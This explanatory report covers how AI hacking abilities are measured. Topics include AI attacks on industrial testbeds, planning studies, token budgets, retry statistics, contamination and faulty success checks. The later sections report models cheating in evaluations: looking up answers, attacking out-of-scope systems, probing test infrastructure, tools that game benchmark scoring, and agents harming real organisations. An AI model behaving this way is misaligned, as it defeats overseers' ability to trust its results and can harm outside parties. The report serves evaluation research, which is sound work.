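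For three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The overall rate also combines two abilities, getting through the office network and handling the control system. A model that got through the office network 30% of the time and then always handled the control system would complete the range in 30% of attempts. So would a model that got through the office network half the time and then handled the control system 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). The first model would be more dangerous to a plant if a criminal had already used a stolen password to get into its office network.

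Testers could separate the two by starting some runs at the edge of the control system. This would have been especially informative in April, when the zero didn't show what the models could do with the industrial part.

The newer version finished the 32-step Last Ones twice as often as the seven-step Cooling Tower. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty when one range's steps are larger or need different knowledge.

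### A laboratory with a real robotic arm

In October 2026 Booz Allen published preliminary results from a testbed in Chantilly, Virginia. The testbed has hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in separate zones like those of a working factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the AI models achieved all eight of Booz Allen's attack objectives. In the last one, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator control and moved it.

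The testers used two advanced models, which they didn't name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). They gave the models the network boundaries and some general instructions, but no source code or engineering documents. The models needed human approval before exploiting a vulnerability or doing anything with a physical effect.

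In one run relevant to the difference between a computer-only test and a realistic one, a model tried to change what the control room's screens showed but edited the wrong version of the display. When nothing changed, it found the version in use and successfully edited that. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. An attacker with access to that gateway could send commands to the machinery while showing operators false information, which is how the fictional water tank would overflow unnoticed.

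In another run, a model went from breaching the outer barrier to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Few human teams could investigate an alert and respond in that time.

The eight out of eight result counts objectives rather than attempts, so it is not a success rate. Some defences held, at least for a while. A controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting that allowed only local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and barriers between zones also slowed the models, though the models often found another route. The approval requirement let a person stop a mistaken or dangerous action. This made the tests safer, but it also means they can't show how often an unsupervised model would break the equipment before reaching its goal.

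The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so an operator who had changed the passwords would be harder to attack. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells products for countering AI attackers, but the movement of a robotic arm is harder to exaggerate than most benchmark scores.

Researchers at the security company Forescout had more trouble with a different task, using AI to adapt existing exploits to programmable logic controllers. They managed both to stop a controller from working and to run their own code on one. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that this took a lot of expert help and more than $500 in AI charges, which it says makes such attacks impractical for criminals. The need for experts may well deter them, but the charges probably wouldn't, since $500 is a quarter of a day's pay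 for a specialist at the rate Google DeepMind uses in its calculations.

The two results are fairly consistent. Running new code on a controller is difficult, but an attacker who can send it valid commands may not need to.

### Plans that work on paper

Later in October, the security company Frenos published a study of ten AI models' ability to plan attacks on industrial systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study's 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. More than four-fifths of the tests were single decisions, but the headline result concerns the complete plans.

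Frenos gave each model information about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the objective. The model had to arrange the actions in a sequence that would achieve the objective, and the researchers used a simulator to check whether the plan would work.

| Models | Share of planning attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
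| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Stronger of two foreign open-weight models | 36.2% |
| Stronger of two US open-weight models | 5.2% |

The much lower figures that press reports often give beside the figure of about 90% are other models' scores on the same planning test, though a reader could easily mistake them for the rate at which the same plans worked when somebody carried them out. The ten models' success rates average between 38% and 43%, depending on the scores of the two models that the table leaves out, so a headline saying that "AI models" in general succeed 90% of the time is wrong. But an attacker would choose one of the best models, so the 90% figure is more relevant to defenders than the average.

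It is harder to say why three frontier models did so badly. They might have been worse at planning, refused some requests or coped poorly with the set-up. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test to find out. Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards. This seems unlikely, because safeguards would make a model refuse requests, and commercial models, which usually have more safeguards, got the highest scores.

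Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos also distinguished between *coverage*, the share of attack routes a model worked out at least once, and *consistency*, the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that tried each of ten routes ten times and succeeded once on each would have 100% coverage and 10% consistency. An attacker with a good simulator could easily discard the 90 bad plans, but one who had to try them on a live plant would risk setting off alarms or stopping the machinery too early.

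Frenos's researchers supplied much of what an attacker would have to discover, and the study didn't show that a model could find a real target, get in and carry out even a correct plan. Some plans skipped necessary steps or assumed privileges the attacker didn't have. Others might pass in the simulator but fail at a site where a controller rejects the command.

Suppose a model produces a valid eight-step attack plan 90% of the time, and each step has an independent 90% chance of working on real equipment. If any failed step ends the attack, the attack succeeds about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). With a 70% chance at each step, it succeeds about 5% of the time, although the planning score is still 90%.

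This calculation somewhat understates what the models can do, because it leaves out retries like the one Booz Allen's model made after editing the wrong display. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that his team had used a relatively simple set-up and that a better one could have given the models more of an advantage. The planning score could therefore understate what the models could plan with better tools, though it could also be too high as a forecast of attacks on real plants.

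Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security assessments that simulate attacks on a "digital twin", a software copy of a customer's plant. In July it announced $1.52 million in new funding and a new version of its AI product for industrial security (Mitchell, 2026, *Frenos raises USD $1.52 million to boost OT security*). A study in which AI plans attacks well inside a simulator is good publicity for such a product. To its credit, the company published the low scores and the limitations along with the alarming result.

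### The Department of Energy's testbeds

The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built two testbeds for AI in the energy sector, Mjölnir and Stormbreaker. Both were announced as tools for utilities and their suppliers, and neither is mainly for ranking AI attackers.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, where users upload and attack AI models that help to run or plan the grid. The tests estimate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or expose private data, and how it performs when something fails. For example, Mjölnir could help a utility that uses AI to forecast electricity demand learn whether an attacker could distort the forecast by tampering with the model's input data. A good result would be evidence that the forecasting model is robust, but not that the utility's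 controllers are secure, since they could still have default passwords.

Stormbreaker, released in July 2026, tests language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. It evaluates the whole AI system, including its instructions, prompts, tools and surroundings. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), operators can use it to see how well AI supports defensive work and how an adversary could use AI. Tests of adversarial use are closer to Cooling Tower.

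The department objects that ordinary benchmarks vary only the model. Stormbreaker lets users change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the AI fails.

A utility considering an AI assistant for its control room could first test it on a fault that is easy to diagnose, then add misleading alarms and missing sensor readings until the assistant gave bad advice. This would show roughly what conditions the assistant could handle, which an average score on a fixed set of questions wouldn't. The utility would still have to check whether conditions in its own control room ever get worse than those in the hardest scenario the assistant passed.

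## How much do budget and number of attempts change a score?

Changing only the token budget, which a Stormbreaker user could do, can greatly affect a hacking score. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs on Zero Energy used a median of 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, at most six of those 12 would have succeeded.

A pass rate measures the combination of a model, a scaffold and a budget. It also depends on whether the score counts single attempts or gives credit for one success in several.

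### More tokens, more successes

Until late 2025, testers could cap an agent's budget fairly low with little effect on scores. Agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so with a larger budget they mostly just took longer to fail. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, this seems to have changed with the models of November 2025. AISI gave agents 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular gave them 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

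Each doubling of the token budget raised success rates in AISI's tests by roughly the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. This pattern must eventually end because success rates can't exceed 100%. A test that stopped at two million tokens would miss five-sixths of the successes this model might achieve with 50 million.

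*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, reports that all ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Mythos Preview), had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. So a score can level off because the model is weak or because the test has little left to measure.

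More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Doubling the limit made hardly any difference. One doubling is also a small step on AISI's scale, so this result doesn't conflict with AISI's. But a tester can't assume that an agent that reached its cap failed because of it.

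The scaffold also has to let the model use its budget. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on long attempts AISI's scaffold condensed the earlier history. AISI can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models. Newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and treat their results as a lower bound. A better scaffold could produce better results with the same model and number of tokens, as Booz Allen's did with Claude Sonnet.

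### Choosing a budget

A 50-million-token attempt at one of AISI's tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Many attackers could afford that. Testers pay much more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which was $100 in the hospital example. The table uses invented numbers to show how this cost might change with the budget.

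| Token cap | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 50 million | $10 | 25% | $40 |
| 500 million | $80 | 32% | $250 |

On their difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular saw the cost per success fall and then rise as the budget cap on each attempt increased. Nearly every attempt fails when the cap is very low, but when it is very high, the attacker pays for long attempts in which the agent took a wrong turn hours earlier.

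AISI suggests that testers look for the cheapest point, which in the table is 50 million tokens. This works well for estimating what a criminal with many possible victims would spend. It is less suitable for estimating the most a model can do, because a government that wanted one particular hospital's records might be willing to pay $250 instead of $40. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, since it shows what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, considers a single score good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, a condition that hacking scores don't currently meet.

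### Trying again

Suppose an agent has a chance p of succeeding in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Two accurate test reports could therefore list scores of 20% and 89% for the same agent, if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

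The 89% matters more to an attacker who can retry cheaply and only has to get in once. A hospital considering the same agent for its own security checks wants it to work the first time, so the 20% is more relevant. Retrying doesn't guarantee the attacker success, though. An agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average has only a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

The formula can be badly wrong if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 20% is an average over ten networks, and the agent always breaks into two of them and never into the other eight. With ten attempts at each network, it would still break into only two.

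Extra tries usually help real agents, but less than they would if every puzzle were equally hard and the tries were independent. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a small model trained for hacking solved 7.7% of the puzzles in one benchmark with one try and 9.6% with two, compared with the 14.8% expected under those assumptions. The gains were already shrinking by the fifth try. However, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) found that the share of problems solved at least once often kept growing as the number of tries rose over four orders of magnitude.

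Outside a test, one attempt can also change the next. A failed attempt may alert the hospital or get the attacker's AI account closed, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed than the formula assumes. But an attacker can save what the agent learned about the network and use it in the next attempt, which makes success more likely. A test that resets the network and the agent's memory before each attempt measures neither effect.

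### One long attempt or ten short ones

An attacker with 100 million tokens could use them on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 10 million each. On the range The Last Ones, none of the short attempts would have succeeded, because no model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, offers an explanation. On any one task, the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed doesn't vary much on a logarithmic scale. If a task usually takes about 30 million tokens, nearly all attempts that stop at three million will fail, however many there are.

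On other kinds of tasks, splitting the budget can help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones on five benchmarks that don't test hacking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the average chance of at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are more like hacking, it rose only from 66% to 72%. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and a few did worse.

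Very long attempts also lose their advantage. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), some agents at first improved faster by continuing one session than they would have by starting again, but at the largest budgets all of them improved more slowly. An attacker with plenty of money would probably do best with several attempts, each long enough to complete the attack.

### What 12 out of 12 shows

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to about 74%. The interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, and a model with a true success rate of 73.5% would succeed 12 times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.735¹²). For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 of its attempts, the lower bound is about 72%. Both bounds are high, so even these small samples are enough to show that both models can reliably take over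 this network.

Small samples are much worse at ranking models with middling scores. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56% for two successes in ten, and from 7% to 65% for three. (The standard approximation is less cautious and gives 11% to 60% for three in ten.) If two models both had a true success rate of 25% and each made ten attempts, their counts would differ about four times in five. So it hardly matters whether GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones two or three times in ten.

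Mythos Preview's improvement on the same range, from three successes to six, is only slightly better evidence. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three would still occur about a quarter of the time. The case for a real improvement is stronger because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one couldn't.

More runs would narrow the intervals, but testers don't need the same number everywhere. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

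### What zero successes can rule out

If a model fails all n attempts, the upper bound of the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 3.7/n when n is fairly large. After 100 failures, the upper bound is about 3.6%. For small n, this approximation is a little too high. After ten failures it gives 37%, while the exact upper bound is 31%.

Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a model that succeeds nearly a third of the time. A model with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time, yet an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts with it would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

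Ruling out a success rate of 1% or higher takes about 370 failed attempts in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 370 attempts would cost about $62,000 for one model on one network. A government institute could pay that for an important case, but hardly for every model it tests.

Repeated failures are evidence against success only at the budget tested. Someone who had run The Last Ones a thousand times with 10 million tokens per attempt would have recorded a thousand failures and estimated a success rate below 0.4%, but Mythos Preview finished it with 100 million tokens.

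### Twelve runs are not twelve networks

The lower bound of 74% applies only to Zero Energy as AISI set it up, including the misconfigured router. If an agent's route depends on one unusual setting, it may succeed every time on that network but fail on any network without it. More runs on the same network wouldn't reveal that dependence.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) shows how much the choice of network can affect a defender's results. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, an AI attacker failed to compromise any of the 15 machines in a simulated military intelligence network. On a simulated company network, the same defender with the same instructions reduced the number of compromised machines by only 45%. A tester who used only one of these networks would have badly misjudged the defender's performance on the other.

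A Stanford course project, described by Ho, in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, tries to put numbers on this kind of variation. Four AI models each spent 30 minutes looking for weaknesses in a business website and 30 minutes on a simulated water-treatment plant. Ho scored how safely they worked, for example whether they kept the service running and avoided exposing private data. The differences between the scores can have several causes:

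- **Model.** Some models score higher than others in every scenario. This accounted for 75.0% of the estimated variation.
- **Scenario.** Some scenarios lower every model's score. This accounted for 2.8%.
- **Interaction.** A model does unusually well or badly in one particular scenario. This accounted for 22.2%.

The interaction is clearest in the number of known weaknesses each model found, which Ho scored separately. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 on the website but only 2 of 10 at the water plant. Claude Haiku found 7 of 11 and 8 of 10. A website owner might rank the two models about equal at finding weaknesses, while a water utility would find Haiku far better. The utility would also have to worry about Haiku's safety, because the plant passed only 17% of its availability checks while Haiku was running.

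Ho's percentages describe safe conduct, so they can't be used as estimates for break-in rates. They are also very rough. Each model had only one run per scenario, so any luck in a run counts as interaction between model and scenario. Two scenarios are far too few to show how much scenarios differ, and the 2.8% could easily be much higher with other scenarios. The model's share is large partly because two models found almost nothing and caused little trouble, so they got identical high safety scores in both scenarios. Ho warns against reading the results as a ranking and asks for more scenarios.

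The same numbers do show why more scenarios would help. If M is the variation due to the model, I is the interaction and n is the number of scenarios, the share of the differences between models' average scores that reflects the models themselves is:

M ÷ (M + I/n)

With Ho's estimates, this is 77% for one scenario, 87% for two and 97% for ten. Running the same scenario ten times would reduce the effect of luck in individual runs but would not change the rest of the interaction. On a fixed budget, testers who want to know about networks in general would often do better with fewer runs on more networks. But a good network is expensive to build, and AISI spent five months working on Zero Energy.

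### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes human experts. To estimate it, AISI timed people on over a third of its short hacking tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It runs a model on all the tasks, fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It compares the best models' horizons with their release dates to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

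In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Over two years, the older rate would make the horizon eight times as long, and the newer rate would make it about 34 times as long. Leaving out any single model still gave a newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, and in May AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

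Other estimates give doubling times of a few months. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found a doubling time of about five months, with the best models completing six-minute tasks at a 50% success rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later noted that the first study gave models only one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, had ten security professionals help calibrate the times for its tasks. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, the best models it tested completed three-hour tasks at a 50% success rate. These studies used different tasks and budgets, so the gap between 4.7 and 5.7 months may mean very little.

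AISI's estimates of eight and 4.7 months also depend on its token budget, which it fixed at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models would have failed most of those anyway, so the cap mainly limits newer models and makes progress look slower than it is.

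By July 2026 AISI had repeated the analysis with 50 million tokens. The horizon of the leading models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours, and the trend for models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper. For illustration only, a trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, but the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than that year.

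The 14-hour estimate also needs some caution, because it seems to extend the curve beyond the longest task in AISI's suite, which in May was one that took an expert 12 hours. The two-hour estimate is odd too, since Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks under the same low cap. AISI may have taken both numbers from a trend fitted to several models, in which case they would understate what the best model could do.

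These estimates predate the Astra models. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wrote in December that there was no evidence the acceleration since April would slow down. But AISI can't estimate a new doubling time from success on a single network, Zero Energy. It would need many tasks that take experts days or weeks, and experts willing to be timed on them.

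## How can a score be wrong?

More runs reduce statistical error, but they don't help if a model has seen the answers or the success check accepts the wrong thing. A model that remembers a puzzle's solution can solve it on every run. Other faults make a capable model look weak. Testers usually discover both kinds of fault only by examining the tasks and what the agent did.

### Answers in the training data

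*Contamination* is the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data. It raises scores. Old capture-the-flag puzzles are especially prone to it because contestants often publish their solutions.

*CTFusion* (2026) compared agents' results on puzzles from 2017 to 2023 with their results on new puzzles in live contests. Most agents succeeded more than twice as often on the old puzzles. Contest ratings suggest that the two sets were about equally hard, but the paper couldn't separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a similar comparison in which researchers identified 71 cases of memorisation. Removing those cases lowered the average success rate by 29%.

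Tests on catalogued flaws in real software have found much less. *SEC-bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on 15 flaws from before their training cutoffs (the dates their training data ended) and 15 from after. Neither model did consistently better on the older flaws. The differences were about 6.7 percentage points, or one flaw in 15, and a sample that small can reveal only a very large effect. Both models are also long out of date. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage on older flaws either, but it gives agents information about the flaw, so they have less to gain from remembering it.

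These results are compatible because a puzzle write-up contains the whole solution, while a catalogue entry may describe only the fault, not how to exploit it. Contamination is probably a bigger problem for puzzle scores than for exploit-writing scores, unless someone has published a working exploit.

Keeping tasks private is one remedy for contamination. CWE-bench, the test of finding and repairing flaws, keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private. The 11 agents' success rates on the public and private tasks differed by 2.7 points on average, with some agents doing better on the public tasks and others on the private ones. The public tasks were also new, so no model could have trained on them, and this difference is a baseline rather than evidence that contamination is small. If next year's models score 15 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination will be the likely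 reason.

Private tasks are expensive to write, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published the other 100 tasks partly so people could inspect them. Private tasks may not stay private, because testers who use a model through its developer's servers send the developer the text of every task.

Testers can instead use flaws that became public after a model's cutoff, but there may be very few. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three. Different combinations of agent and model produced 16 results in each setting, but these counted the same three flaws repeatedly, so the paper warns against comparing success rates based on them. Its benchmark also requires the agent to demonstrate a specific ability, such as reading a value from a random place in memory, so the agent can't simply copy a published exploit. This takes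 little effort, but the agent may still remember how the flaw works.

Tests on current software with no known flaw, such as CatastropheBench, protect best against memorized answers, because no solution has been published. However, some tasks may be unsolvable, and testers have to report each zero-day an agent finds.

### Faulty tasks and success checks

An impossible task lowers every model's score, and testers can mistake the failures for a limit on what models can do. Testers can guard against this by first completing each task by the intended route. CWE-bench includes a task only if a reference repair passes and the unrepaired program fails. This check takes much more work for exploits, because an expert may need days to write one.

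A success check that is too generous pushes scores up. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two such checks in their own benchmark of flaws in web applications. In one task, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server. An agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept passing, even though the attack was rather complex. The agent was contacting the server itself, and the check counted any contact as a success. After the team limited the server to traffic from the website, success rates fell by up to 10%.

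The other check searched a database's logs for a certain command but didn't confirm that the database had run it. The new version requires the agent to extract data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. That figure must be a relative drop or refer only to the nine tasks affected by the change, because nine of the benchmark's 40 tasks can't lower an overall score by 32.5 percentage points. Someone who compared an old score with a new one could wrongly conclude that agents had become worse at hacking.

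Agents can also exploit the scoring system. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2026) presents BenchJack, an AI tool that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. The team ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks, where it found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. The most common serious flaws were that the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, or that the scoring program relied on output the agent could alter.

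The ten benchmarks cover programming, web browsing and other computer work, but not hacking. The result also shows what an agent could do, not what the models on the leaderboards did. However, Wang, Li and colleagues cite a real case. The programming model IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on a well-known benchmark, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official repair from the project's history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

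Repairing a benchmark after its release may not be enough. One round of repairs stopped nearly all of BenchJack's original tricks, but when the team ran the tool again, it found new ones. The share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by at least half in only four benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10% in all four and zero in two of them. In these four, the agent was well separated from the scoring from the start, and the other benchmarks would need a redesign.

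In ExploitBench, the agent can alter and rebuild its own copy of the browser engine, but Lee and Brumley grade its exploits on untouched copies.

Checks can also be too strict, which lowers scores. A check that expects one particular repair will reject other correct repairs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges examine repairs, then reviewed the cases where the judges and the check disagreed. They found that the check had rejected some good repairs and accepted some incomplete ones. This remedy takes a lot of work, mainly because people have to review the disputed cases and every task.

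### Cheating by the model

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to 0dev's *UK AI Safety Institute reports cheating behaviors in frontier AI models*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per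 model, so these rates correspond to 67, 60 and 37 runs. The seven-run difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be chance.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and the model attempting it tried so persistently to reach the institute's test infrastructure that it set off a security alert.

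AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the runs. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Asking the models was less reliable, since they didn't consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A tester who relied only on the models' answers or their written reasoning would miss many attempts.

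In AISI's tests, more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones. NIST describes a study with a different result, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, so these rates probably overstate how often the same models would cheat on a fair test.

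A model's attempt to cheat raises its score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI says its staff read transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the published results. This finding doesn't cover any cheating the staff missed. The review also delays results, which is a problem when a company wants to release a model within weeks.

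Blocking the internet prevents one common form of cheating. In one case NIST mentions, blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. But blocking all access can make agents look weaker than they are, so CAISI runs only its programming tests fully offline and allows limited access in its hacking tests.

### What reading the transcripts changes

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a careful reading can change a score. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models web search tools and 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench. Each model tried every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions. The first had no rule against cheating, the second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

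With no rule, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average. When the researchers removed every pass that involved cheating, the average fell to 26.1%. Every model but one cheated or tried to. The table shows six of the models. A "clean" pass is one in which the reviewers found no cheating.

| Model | Passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, told to be legitimate | Clean passes, threatened with failure |
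|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Judged by passes alone, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 look equally good, with 19 each. After a review of the transcripts, GPT-5.5 seems almost twice as good, with 15 clean passes to Opus 4.8's eight. But once the instructions asked for a legitimate solution, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles cleanly. It had apparently looked up answers to many puzzles it could solve by itself.

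Subtracting the cheated passes therefore corrects one error but introduces another. Across all the models, clean passes rose from 26% of attempts with no rule to 36% with the milder rule and 34% with the stricter one. An estimate of about 35% seems fairer than either 41.5% or 26.1%, at least for models that can't look up the answers. To get that estimate, testers have to rerun the test with clear rules, which takes more work than marking the cheated runs as failures. The changes for individual models are quite uncertain because each model made only one attempt per puzzle.

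Calling all of this "cheating" is also debatable, because the first set of instructions let the models use every tool they had, including web search. The label matters little for the score, since a copied answer isn't evidence of hacking skill even if the rules allowed copying.

Even under the strictest instructions, eight models still cheated to get at least one pass, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test environment.

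On the same benchmark, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported in 2025 that cheating produced a successful answer in at least 0.3% of runs. When Kouremetis and colleagues set no rule against looking up answers, the comparable figure was 78 of 506 runs, or about 15%. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. That doesn't explain this difference well, because CAISI's instructions for Cybench didn't forbid looking up answers either. Newer models, a dedicated search tool and a more thorough review are more likely reasons.

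In June 2026 METR (2026) had an even harder time with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR was estimating the model's time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate:

- **Cheating counts as failure.** The estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- **METR discards the runs with cheating.** The estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks have no data left.
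- **Cheating counts as success.** The estimate is more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first may well be too low, because a model that cheats on a long task leaves no evidence of whether it could have done the task properly. Opus 4.8's count of eight clean passes may be too low for the same reason.

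The Dreadnode review covered about 168,000 messages. An AI judge did well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. The team added a program that searched for suspicious commands, had the judge recheck whatever the program flagged, and had a person resolve the remaining disagreements.

Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders do some of this work. CAISI notes that when people discovered a loophole in a programming benchmark, they could use the published transcripts to assess how it had affected the leaderboard. But transcripts of successful runs contain solutions, and future models may train on them. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request, which protects the benchmark but slows outside checks.

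### Harm outside the test

In 2026 some evaluations led agents to act against real organisations outside the test, as AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclose. A success gained this way isn't valid evidence of the ability the task was supposed to measure, so testers have to find and exclude such runs. Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed 141,006 past runs, and the earliest was by then about three months old.

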